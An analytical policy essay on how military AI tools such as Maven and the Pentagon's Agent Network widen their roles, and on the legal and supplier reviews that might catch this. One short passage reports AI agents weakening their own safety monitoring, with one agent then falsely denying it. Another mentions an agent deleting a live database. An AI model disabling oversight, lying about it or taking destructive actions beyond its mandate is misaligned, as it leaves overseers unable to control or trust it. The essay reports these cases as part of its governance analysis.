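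The Pentagon is building a more ambitious version called Agent Network. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are building on the technology behind Maven. The January memo described Agent Network's scope as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". In June 2026 the Department of War's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, said the agents would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". It also said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

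The memo and the announcement are compatible, since agents can help with every step of the kill chain and leave the decision to a person. But the promise covers only permission to act, which is one of the five ways a role can widen, and not how much the agents influence the person's choice. If agents scan thousands of reports and show a commander four options, they have already done much of the selecting, and the commander will probably never consider a fifth. A short list is still useful, because no commander could read all the reports. But an inspector who wanted to know how a target was chosen would have to check what the agents left out as well as who approved the strike.

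Somebody would also have to know which agents exist. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quotes a Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network. The official was enthusiastic about letting people "build their own agents", but called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and thought governing them all would be nearly impossible. The article mentions a company whose agent wiped a live database. An agent can do that only if somebody has given it permission to delete things, whether or not they thought about the consequences.

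### Human review that becomes a formality

If reviewers stop checking what they approve, the system's settings stay the same. The policy still requires a person to press the approval button, and the log still contains a name. To notice this, a supervisor would have to look at how long each approval took and how often reviewers said no, or insert known mistakes among the alerts and count how many the reviewers caught.

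The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures and maps, has been unusually open about removing people from part of its work. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the agency labels software-produced intelligence to show whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the report or did both. Whitworth, its director at the time, wanted readers to be able to judge the risk and ask questions. He also said that targeting might require accepting "that a human needs to double check". The label is a good record of where human review has stopped, but it is less useful if it disappears when the report becomes one layer among many on a commander's map.

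In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how well people double-check. Participants briefly saw a series of aerial images marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then had to recall which was which and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. After each first answer, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected by chance.

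The participants were not trained drone crews, and the task was deliberately uncertain. Someone relying on a fading memory might sensibly give weight to a second opinion. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, provides a harder test because its participants were experts. In that study, 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. The drop was larger for inexperienced radiologists, from about 80% to 20%.

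Training does not solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. That group averaged 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the doctors who received unaltered advice. The trial was small, but of the three it is the closest to how people now use language models at work, and the effect was smaller than in the other two.

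A little knowledge of AI may even make people trust it more. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with help from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a modest amount of knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This is a little worrying for a system like Maven, whose standard operator course will last eight hours.

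These experiments measure the effect of wrong advice, and they do not show that people would do better with no advice. Organisations want good advice because it raises accuracy. But it is dangerous to count a person's approval as an independent check when it mostly repeats the machine's answer.

In the coastguard example, suppose an officer reviews every alert, dismisses 90% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones. About 43 smugglers and 100 honest vessels remain, so 30% of the alerts that pass review are correct. If the officer approves everything, the figure goes back to 4.5%, but the coastguard can still truthfully say that a person reviewed every case. Even 30% would be far too low to justify using force. If the officer looks only at the data the agent used, the figure will be lower than 30%, because the two will tend to make the same mistakes.

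Speed makes these problems worse. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Even a conscientious officer who has a minute for each alert cannot do the review that the 30% figure depends on.

### When the agent exceeds its instructions

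In all these cases, people widened the system's role or let it widen. An agent can also go beyond what anyone intended. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

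### Where the comparison with the Predator fails

The Predator's new hardware at least gave Congress and the treaty lawyers a chance to ask questions, but changing an agent's sharing settings or instructions may cost nothing and involve no one outside the office that makes the change. The January memo also sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

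AI agents also differ from drones in number. The Air Force had 16 Predators in 2000, whereas the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal is meant to give three million people access to AI models. Officials could feasibly review every change to 16 aircraft, but when thousands of employees build their own agents, most of the checking has to be automatic or limited to the riskiest permissions.

Some manufacturers can now also change a tool's possible uses without the customer knowing. General Atomics could not have armed the Air Force's Predators overnight without the Air Force knowing, but Flock remotely changed what Mountain View's camera data could be used for, and the police took more than a year to find out.

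In other respects software is easier to control. The Mountain View police turned off the statewide setting as soon as they found it, whereas an air force that has bought missiles and trained crews has strong reasons to keep using them. Software can also keep far better records. Accounts of the Predator's laser in Kosovo depend on conflicting memories, but the University of Washington researchers reconstructed thousands of searches within months from logs the system produced automatically. Those logs were useful only because Flock kept them and someone outside the police asked to see them.

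The CIA's later use of signature strikes is a closer parallel to AI agents than the arming of the drones, because the strikes required no new kind of hardware.

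## Reviews before fielding and at each change of purpose

Most reviews of military technology begin when somebody builds or buys something. Signature strikes required neither, so they would not have set off such a review. The trigger for a review therefore matters as much as its scope. This section tests the rules below against four of the changes already described: the laser designator of 1999, the Hellfire missile, the signature strikes that began around 2008, and Maven's move into targeting from about 2020. Some of the rules are newer than these events and others are European, so this section considers what would have happened if they had applied.

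| Mechanism | What sets it off | Who decides | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons review | A new weapon, means or method of warfare | The state itself, usually through military lawyers | Whether international law forbids its use |
| Pentagon directive 3000.09 | A plan to develop or field an autonomous weapon, or to change an approved one substantially | Three senior Pentagon officials | Human judgement, testing, risks to bystanders, legality |
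| Purpose limitation in EU data-protection law | A new use of personal data | The organisation holding the data, then regulators and courts | Whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one |
| EU AI Act | The sale or first use of a high-risk AI system, or a substantial modification | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside assessor | Risks from the intended purpose and from foreseeable misuse |
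| Pre-agreed change plan for US medical devices | A change outside the agreed plan | The Food and Drug Administration | Whether the device is still safe and effective |

### Weapons reviews and the dispute over decision support

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to check whether international law would prohibit a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974. Reviewers mainly check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether troops can aim it at a military target. They judge the weapon by its normal use, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

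The laser designator would probably have escaped review. It did no damage itself, Navy helicopters already carried the same turret, and the Predator was not yet a weapon, so adding the designator did not count as modifying one. A lawyer who reviewed it would have checked that it was not designed to blind people, which a 1995 protocol forbids, and then cleared it.

Adding the Hellfire clearly turned the Predator into a weapon. But the Hellfire was a lawful anti-tank missile with a good guidance system, so reviewers would almost certainly have approved it. Like the lawyers who cleared the armed Predator under the INF Treaty, they would have had little reason to ask whom it would kill. Whether a missile may lawfully hit a particular house depends on who is inside, and military lawyers normally judge that strike by strike.

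The best argument for reviewing signature strikes rests on the word "method". A rule that lets crews fire at unidentified people because of their behaviour is a way of using weapons, even if the weapons are old. A reviewer could also usefully have asked how reliably that behaviour separates fighters from civilians. But the Pentagon's reviews cover the acquisition and modification of weapons, not new ways of using them, and they don't apply to the CIA, which is a separate agency.

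Lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support system such as Maven is a "means or method of warfare". Those who think it is can point out that the drafters added these words to "weapon", so the article must cover some things that do no damage themselves. They can also argue that software that ranks targets may affect who dies more than the choice of missile does. Those who disagree argue that armies have long used maps, radios and binoculars in attacks without legally reviewing them, and that the commander who orders an attack must obey the law of war whatever tools are used.

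Both sides have a point, and it is probably sensible to require a review once software begins to nominate or rank targets. Under this test, binoculars and the video labelling of 2017 would not need a review, but the list of strike options would. The shared map is harder to classify because both patrols and gunners use it.

Even a state that accepted this test would have trouble applying it to Maven, because the software changed so often. A legal review of one version would be of little use in judging a version two years later. It might not even hold for the same version in another country, since the algorithms' accuracy fell sharply in snow and in jungle.

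### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), deals better with later changes. It applies its strictest review to weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve such a weapon before formal development. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research.

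A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside what officials originally reviewed and approved. This list is good for detecting a change of role, because a new kind of target can be enough on its own to require a review. Vehicles in Kosovo and a man in a house in Afghanistan would surely count as different kinds of targets.

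But the directive would not have covered the Predator, so that list would not have applied to it. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, such as an aircraft carrying only a laser. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, and gives laser-guided munitions as an example, which would include the Hellfire. The Predator was also not autonomous, because its crew chose every target.

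The directive deals with the transfer of decisions from people to machines, so it does little when people lower their own standards. It lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to attack it. A general class of targets does not qualify, so a drone that fired by itself at anyone whose behaviour fitted a pattern would be autonomous and need senior approval. A crew that applies the same pattern in a signature strike needs no such approval, even if the evidence is equally poor.

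Maven would have avoided the senior review too. The directive does not apply if Maven isn't a weapon system, and if it is one, it still looks semi-autonomous, a category that includes systems that find and track potential targets, draw an operator's attention to them and prioritise those selected. A semi-autonomous system can skip the senior review as long as an operator selects the targets. It must still go through realistic testing and a legal review, and Pentagon guidance is supposed to require a written record, before development and again before fielding, of why it is exempt. Such a record would have been valuable for Maven because somebody would have had to state, on a known date, that the system now helped with targeting and that a person still made the choice.

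The review date would have depended on what counts as fielding. The directive defines it as operational use, including that of a prototype, so an office cannot avoid review by calling a working system a prototype. Exercises and experiments don't count. This is reasonable, because nobody fires at real people in an exercise. But Maven acquired much of its targeting role in exercises, so generals would already have wanted the system by the time a review was due.

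CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after the White House ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, proposes treating the software that directs an attack as a weapon system. This would close the gap for software that fires without human approval. It would do much less about Maven, because the proposed definition still covers only agents that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* identifies the remaining problem, which is that AI agents can now combine data and propose courses of action to a commander, and it is unclear where they fit in the Pentagon's categories.

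The same article describes weapons that are semi-autonomous only because their owners have decided to use them that way. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly complete a mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. A change of policy could remove the operator without any change to the drone. The directive sensibly requires senior review for a weapon with both kinds of mode, and the exemption applies only if the weapon has no mode "intended" to be autonomous. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to review everything its permissions allow, not just what it currently does. The directive's weak point is the word "intended", since a buyer can always say that it has no plans to use a feature.

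#### The revision ordered in 2026

The latest public version of the directive took effect in January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rapid update could put service members and allies at risk, and asked what would protect them if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

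The existing version is more permissive than many people assume. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The required "human judgment over the use of force" can come well before an attack. According to another Congressional Research Service report (2026), a person may assess the area and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

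Outsiders know very little about how the review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department was still saying little about its reviews nine months after the current version of the directive took effect. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the review stops any weapons without knowing how many the officials have considered and how many they have refused.

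### Purpose limitation and the compatibility test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, is unusual because a new use can set it off without any new equipment. An organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not then process it in a way that is incompatible with them. Article 6 lists what the organisation should consider when it has a new purpose in mind:

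- how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one;
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned;
- how sensitive the data is;
- what the new use could do to those people;
- whether there are safeguards, such as encryption.

Suppose a delivery company records its vans' locations to plan routes. Using the records to tell customers when a parcel will arrive is closely linked to that purpose and harms nobody. Using them to discipline drivers for long breaks is less closely linked, and the drivers may not have expected it and could lose their jobs. The company can skip the test if it has valid consent, or if the new use is authorised by a law that is necessary and proportionate for an aim such as public security.

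The company makes the first assessment itself, so the test has the same weakness as reviews that relied on the Air Force's account of the Predator. A regulator or court can overrule the company, but only if somebody complains or investigates. Kornweitz adds that it is often unclear what makes a purpose incompatible, and that police and intelligence agencies have mandates broad enough to override the principle in the name of national security.

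The GDPR does not apply to national security, and police work falls under a separate EU directive. If a test like the GDPR's had applied to the American cases, it would have missed the laser and the missile, which changed the aircraft more than the use of its data. Signature strikes, however, are almost a textbook example of what the test is for, because video collected to identify people became grounds for killing them. The two purposes were closely linked, but the consequences were extremely serious.

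Maven is a less clear case, because the Pentagon could have argued that it had always collected drone video to support operations. Work's 2017 memo had also left room for other intelligence uses. Almost any use would fit a purpose that broad. Purpose limitation works only if somebody insists on a narrow purpose at the start, when sponsors have good reason to keep it vague.

Kornweitz describes a proposal by the legal scholars Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou to build the limit into police software, which would stop when a use may be incompatible and wait for a person to clear it. Kornweitz objects that stopping can also hurt people, such as those who need their data processed before they can get documents. That objection is fair if the whole system stops, but weaker if only a single search does. A bigger difficulty is how the software would determine the purpose of a search. The police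 officers who gave vague reasons for licence-plate searches would presumably do the same here.

### Eurodac and changes made by law

Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, is an example of a legislature itself changing a tool's purpose. A 2000 regulation created the database, which opened in January 2003, for a narrow administrative purpose. EU rules usually make one country responsible for an asylum claim, and the fingerprints let officials check whether an applicant had already claimed asylum or crossed the border elsewhere.

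The European Commission proposed giving police access to the database in 2009, dropped the idea from a new draft in 2010 and restored it in 2012. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, objected that the Commission had not shown that police needed access. Parliament and the member states still adopted the change in 2013. Since July 2015, police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, have been able to search the database in cases of terrorism and other serious crime. They must first try other fingerprint databases, and they need reasonable grounds to believe the search will substantially help in a specific case.

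A third regulation, adopted in 2024 and applicable since June 2026, widened Eurodac's purpose further to include helping to control irregular migration. The database now holds facial images and identity details as well as fingerprints, and covers children from the age of six instead of fourteen.

Eurodac is a poor example of function creep by Koops's definition. The changes to it were explicit, and legislators argued about them for years, unlike the spread of Denmark's DNA database to burglary. The legislators also attached conditions to police searches of Eurodac, which a police force extending its own access might not have done.

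But asylum seekers had no vote in those debates and could not refuse to give their fingerprints. The 2013 change also applied to prints already in the database, so prints taken for one purpose could be searched for another. Purpose limitation protects people against an official who quietly finds a new use for their data, but much less against a parliamentary majority, which can amend the law that defines the purpose. Courts can still strike down a disproportionate law, but they could not guarantee in 2000 how a legislature would want to use the data in 2024.

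### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to regulating a change of role directly. It puts its main duties on the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it. The provider must state the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use, and assess the risks of that purpose. Instructions, advertising and sales statements count as evidence of the purpose, so a provider cannot easily describe one purpose to customers and another to regulators.

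The provider must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. If Kornweitz is right that repurposing is normal, a provider can hardly call it unforeseeable.

A system can need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the act or changes the intended purpose. The customer can become responsible too. Kornweitz gives the example of a system that controls workers' access to company grounds and later tracks their attendance. An employer that turned an AI system of this kind into a tool for monitoring and evaluating staff, which the act treats as high-risk, would take on the provider's legal duties. So would a company that used a general-purpose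 agent to rank job applicants.

This rule is well designed because it puts the burden of the change on whoever makes it. It still depends on the employer noticing that a change in settings or instructions has altered the purpose. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess themselves, without an outside body, so a mistaken or convenient description of the purpose could go uncorrected for a long time.

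The act would not have covered any of the four American changes, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Without that exclusion, it would probably have covered only Maven, whose intended purpose did change. The Predator's laser and missile were not AI, and people applied the patterns used for signature strikes.

The exclusion also works in only one direction. The act covers a military system once police start using it, and whoever puts it to that use must make sure that it complies. But the act stops covering a civilian system when an army adopts it for purely military use, just when the system's mistakes could become deadly. The EU had a legal reason for this, since national security remains the responsibility of its member states. Still, the exclusion means that Europe's most detailed rules on changes of purpose would not cover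 a repeat of Maven.

The original act would have applied most high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The rules would be delayed until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing, border control and employment, and until August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules.

### Agreeing changes in advance

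Since December 2022, US law has allowed predetermined change control plans for medical software that its makers want to keep improving. These plans are a compromise. Requiring a new application for every update to a program that reads heart scans would leave patients stuck with old versions, but if no update needed one, the approval would soon mean very little.

The maker submits the plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, it might retrain its software on images from another brand of scanner, as long as accuracy on an agreed set of test images does not fall. It could not use the plan to adapt the software to diagnose a different disease, because the FDA expects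 changes to stay within the device's intended use. The EU AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn after sale.

The same method would suit an AI agent. For the coastguard agent that flags possible smugglers, a plan might look like this:

| Proposed change | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Add a second radar feed | Allowed if the false-alarm rate on a fixed test stays at or below 1% |
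| Replace the model with a newer one | Allowed after the same test and a comparison of old and new alerts |
| Share alerts with the navy | Review, because the navy may act on them differently |
| Read crew members' phone records | Review, with a say for whoever holds the records |
| Order a port to hold a vessel | Review by somebody outside the coastguard |
| Look for migrants | Outside the plan, so the coastguard needs a new approval |

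The main advantage of a list of permitted changes is that nobody has to foresee the harmful use. If nobody thought of arming a drone, an impact assessment leaves its owner free to arm it, whereas a list of permitted changes requires the owner to ask permission first. This partly answers Collingridge's objection that early predictions are unreliable, since whoever writes the list needs to predict only the routine changes.

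A plan written for the Predator in 1996 would probably have allowed better cameras, radios and engines. The laser designator would then have needed a review in April 1999, earlier than under any of the other rules. During a war, the reviewers would surely have approved it, and perhaps rightly. But they would have had to record that the aircraft now took part in strikes, and to review the missile a year later. Maven's map and its list of strike options would also have needed approval if its plan had been limited to labelling video. Signature strikes would have needed approval only if the aircraft's plan had covered the evidence required before firing as well as the equipment.

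The FDA can reject a vague plan and keep the device off the market, which gives makers a strong reason to be specific. An office that approves its own agents does not face that pressure. A plan that allowed "improved analysis for operational users" would look acceptable on paper but permit nearly any change.

### How well people have foreseen later uses

Despite Collingridge's doubts, legislatures have kept trying to predict the consequences of technology. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it cut the office's funding in 1995. The office had closed by the time the House voted to fund a demonstration with an armed Predator. EU law now requires organisations to assess the effect on people's rights before they begin high-risk processing of personal data, and to review that assessment when the risk changes. The AI Act adds a similar duty for public bodies and some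 companies before they first use certain high-risk systems.

Such predictions have a mixed record in the handful of cases available. In 1998 the Congressional Budget Office correctly predicted that drones would fly strike missions, but the missions began much earlier than it expected. Allen and C4ISRNET were right that Maven's software could help with targeting. Danish politicians did not foresee that their DNA database would be extended to burglary cases.

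A prediction that function creep is unlikely is harder to check. Kornweitz notes that an advisory report for the Dutch government rated the likelihood of function creep in a Covid-19 tracing app as low. If nobody misused the app, the estimate may have been good, or the app may not have lasted long enough for anyone to find another use for it.

The people most exposed to a system sometimes see a danger that its designers miss. Kornweitz describes how the World Food Programme, the UN's food-aid agency, kept biometric data on people receiving aid in conflict areas and then announced a partnership with Palantir to improve its logistics. Palantir did not receive the personal data. But Red Crescent workers in Syria, who helped distribute the aid, feared that the Assad government would suspect them of passing data to American agencies and retaliate. Asking the aid workers beforehand would have taken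 little effort, whereas an assessment of what the software could do would have missed this danger, because it came from what other people might reasonably believe about the software.

Misuse scenarios can help even when they predict nothing. In a Just Security scenario, a brigade with no bad intentions or secret plan sends a swarm of drones after a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. Directive 3000.09 does not settle whether the swarm may now hunt for the tanks one by one, or who would be responsible if it hit something else. The scenario exposes this gap in the rules before anyone has to make the decision with drones already in the air.

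In these cases people did fairly well at foreseeing the kind of use and much worse at foreseeing its date, its scale and the people it would affect. The Congressional Budget Office did not predict anything like the campaign in Pakistan. Allen and C4ISRNET gave good warnings, but no rule required anyone to act when those warnings came true. An assessment would be more useful if it named the event that should reopen it. A rule such as "If anybody proposes to put a weapon on this aircraft, the committee must approve it again" requires very little foresight and would have been easy to check.

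### Reviewing an agent when its role changes

Several American proposals of 2026 would add such records or reviews. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would write the review in directive 3000.09 into law, require the military to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and set up a system for collecting reports on failures and near misses. The House Armed Services Committee included an AI incident-reporting programme in its own draft, but left the Pentagon much more freedom over the rest. Records of target selection might have settled whether Maven played a part in the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

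The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires annual reviews of directive 3000.09 and of other agencies' AI policies, which should stop the rules from becoming badly out of date. But the reviews cover policies, not individual systems, and a year is a long time for software that gains users as fast as Maven does.

The memorandum also aims to prevent companies from materially modifying an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A rule like that would have helped the police in Mountain View. But it wouldn't cover changes the government makes itself, and the government will usually be the one that adds a new permission or a new group of users.

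The same memorandum rescinded a rule that did cover such changes. Guidance issued under President Biden in October 2024 listed AI uses that national-security agencies had to avoid, and others that required a risk assessment and testing because of their possible impact. Because the guidance applied to uses and not just to weapons, an agency could not escape it by arguing that its software was only decision support. The memorandum ordered a replacement policy within 90 days.

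A workable rule for AI agents would tie review to the five ways a role can widen. New users, new data, new permissions and edited instructions all leave a record that software can detect, so the system could refuse to apply a change until someone with the right authority approved it. The fifth, the decline of human review into a formality, leaves no such record, so an inspector would have to check for it regularly.

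#### The objection that review is slow or becomes routine

Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports on an attempt to speed up the Pentagon's historically lengthy process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Delay can kill people, because troops without such a weapon are exposed to the drones it would have stopped. CSIS argues more broadly that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. The point is sound, although CSIS also writes that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is truly autonomous from start to finish.

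The Predator's history suggests that a serious review need not take long, since the treaty question delayed the armed version by only a few months. That delay was tolerable for one aircraft type but would be far too long for an AI agent whose settings change every week.

Most changes have to go without human review. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 agents, each of which changes once a month, and a proper review takes an hour. Reviewing every change would take 10,000 hours a month, or about 63 people working full time. If only 3% of the changes involve permission to act, outside users or a new purpose, two people could review those, and automatic tests could cover the rest. These numbers are invented, but the saving depends on only a small share of changes needing human review, which is probably true in practice too.

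Fewer reviews would also make each one less likely to become routine. A reviewer who sees two hundred harmless requests in a row will be inclined to approve the next, just as the radiologists were inclined to accept a computer's suggestion. Publishing the number of requests that reviewers refuse or send back would help. If that number stayed at zero for a year or two, it would be reasonable to suspect that nobody was reading the requests, although they might all have been excellent.

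Reviewers also need staff and test results to refuse approval with confidence. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. According to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

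## Limits set by suppliers and exporters

Reviewers inside the Pentagon depend on it for their budget and authority, but suppliers are more independent. A company can forbid certain uses of its product, and a state that exports weapons can set end-use conditions, which limit how the buyer may use the weapons. Most such limits work only if the supplier knows something about what the buyer is doing.

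| How the supplier restricts use | How the limit works | What the supplier must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Customers agree to a list of banned uses | Enough of their activity to notice a breach, unless somebody else reports it |
| Contract terms | The supplier can sue or end the contract | Evidence of a breach that would convince a court |
| Technical limits | The supplier leaves out hardware or trains a model to refuse | Nothing after delivery, but a refusal works only if the request reveals its purpose |
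| Monitoring | Software or staff check how customers use the product | Requests and answers, and ideally what happens afterwards |
| Withdrawal of service | The supplier stops access, updates or spare parts | Which customer to cut off, and it must still control something the customer needs |

A request often doesn't show what the answer will be used for. If an analyst asks an AI model which lorries in a photograph are fuel tankers, the answer could help somebody supply a convoy or bomb one.

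### Export rules for drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) classifies missiles and drones by range and payload, so exporters don't have to guess what a buyer intends. The G7 countries set it up in 1987 as an informal arrangement, and it now has 35 members. They agree to presume strongly against exporting any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. An unarmed surveillance drone that meets that threshold also falls into the strictest category, since a buyer could replace its cameras with a warhead.

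The founders set the limit at 500 kilograms because a simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly that much. The Predator was designed to carry less than half of that, so it belonged in the looser category, where governments decide on exports case by case. The limit therefore did little to restrict the Predator, even though the aircraft could kill a person inside a house.

The United States has also loosened its reading of the rules. In July 2020 the first Trump administration said it would treat drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as part of the looser category. In September 2025 the second Trump administration announced that it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. As a result, the 500-kilogram limit, though still in the regime's guidelines, is not much of an obstacle to American sales as of 2026.

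End-use conditions restrict what buyers may do after the sale. The Arms Export Control Act limits the purposes for which buyers may use American arms and forbids them to pass the arms on without permission. In 2015 the State Department added principles for military drones, including a ban on using them for unlawful surveillance or unlawful force against the buyer's own population.

These conditions can catch a change of role when it needs the exporter's help. Italy had bought unarmed Reapers, the Predator's larger successor, and needed American approval to arm them, which it got in 2015 after several years. It could hardly have fitted American missiles without the United States noticing. Once a buyer has an armed drone, the exporter knows much less about how it is used. The Pentagon's inspectors mostly check that the buyer still has the equipment and is keeping it secure, so they learn little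 about whom the buyer has killed with it.

Canada discovered a breach of export assurances only after the equipment had been used in a war. It had licensed sensor turrets to Turkey, whose drones used them to find and mark targets. In 2020 evidence emerged that Azerbaijan was using these drones against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. Canada suspended the exports that October and cancelled the permits in April 2021, saying that this use broke Turkey's assurances. The drones' manufacturer switched to a Turkish-made turret.

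A supplier can also build limits on use into the aircraft. General Atomics made an export version of the Predator without weapon fittings, and the United Arab Emirates agreed to buy it in 2013. The Emirates also bought armed drones from China, which does not belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR).

### Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

Google's 2018 principles, which followed its decision to leave Maven, ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. The pledge bound only Google, which could withdraw it without anyone else's consent. As Kraus notes, the company did so in February 2025. Its leaders argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them protect national security. That July, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon,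 Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

Until January 2024, OpenAI banned the use of its models for "military and warfare". It then removed those words but kept its bans on developing weapons and harming people. The new rule is more reasonable in some ways, since armies also have harmless uses for the models, such as scheduling dental appointments. But it is much harder to enforce, because OpenAI now has to know what military customers do with the answers, not just who they are.

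Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli intelligence unit shows that a supplier may know little about how a customer uses its technology, even when the supplier runs the computers. In May 2025 the company said that a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, opened a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

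Smith said the reviewers had not looked at the unit's files, because Microsoft protects its customers' privacy. They had used the company's own business records, including accounts and emails, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. Microsoft had therefore already held some of the evidence, but it couldn't tell from large storage bills what a customer was storing, and journalists had to find that out. Microsoft could then cut off the services because they ran on its own servers. But the Guardian's sources said the unit had moved the data within days of the August report and planned to take it to Amazon.

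### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had less information to act on than Microsoft. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and CSIS reports that Claude powered Maven's language tools. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

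Anthropic's limits on Claude covered two uses it had foreseen and objected to. Helping to choose targets was not one of them, and neither limit would have stopped Maven's move into targeting, because a person still formally approves each strike. The Pentagon reportedly used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran.

The court found that these limits were purely contractual. The Pentagon or its contractors ran the model, and Anthropic could not stop a breach because it could not alter the model after delivery or shut it down. Anthropic also could not detect a breach, because it could not read their requests or see the risk scores that monitoring software gave each one.

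The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school in Minab. He also said that a human makes the final decision. If the head of the company could not find out about the best-known strike of the war, the company was unlikely to notice a gradual change in how analysts used Claude. Manson told The Wire China that even companies willing to do defence work do not learn precisely how the military uses their technology.

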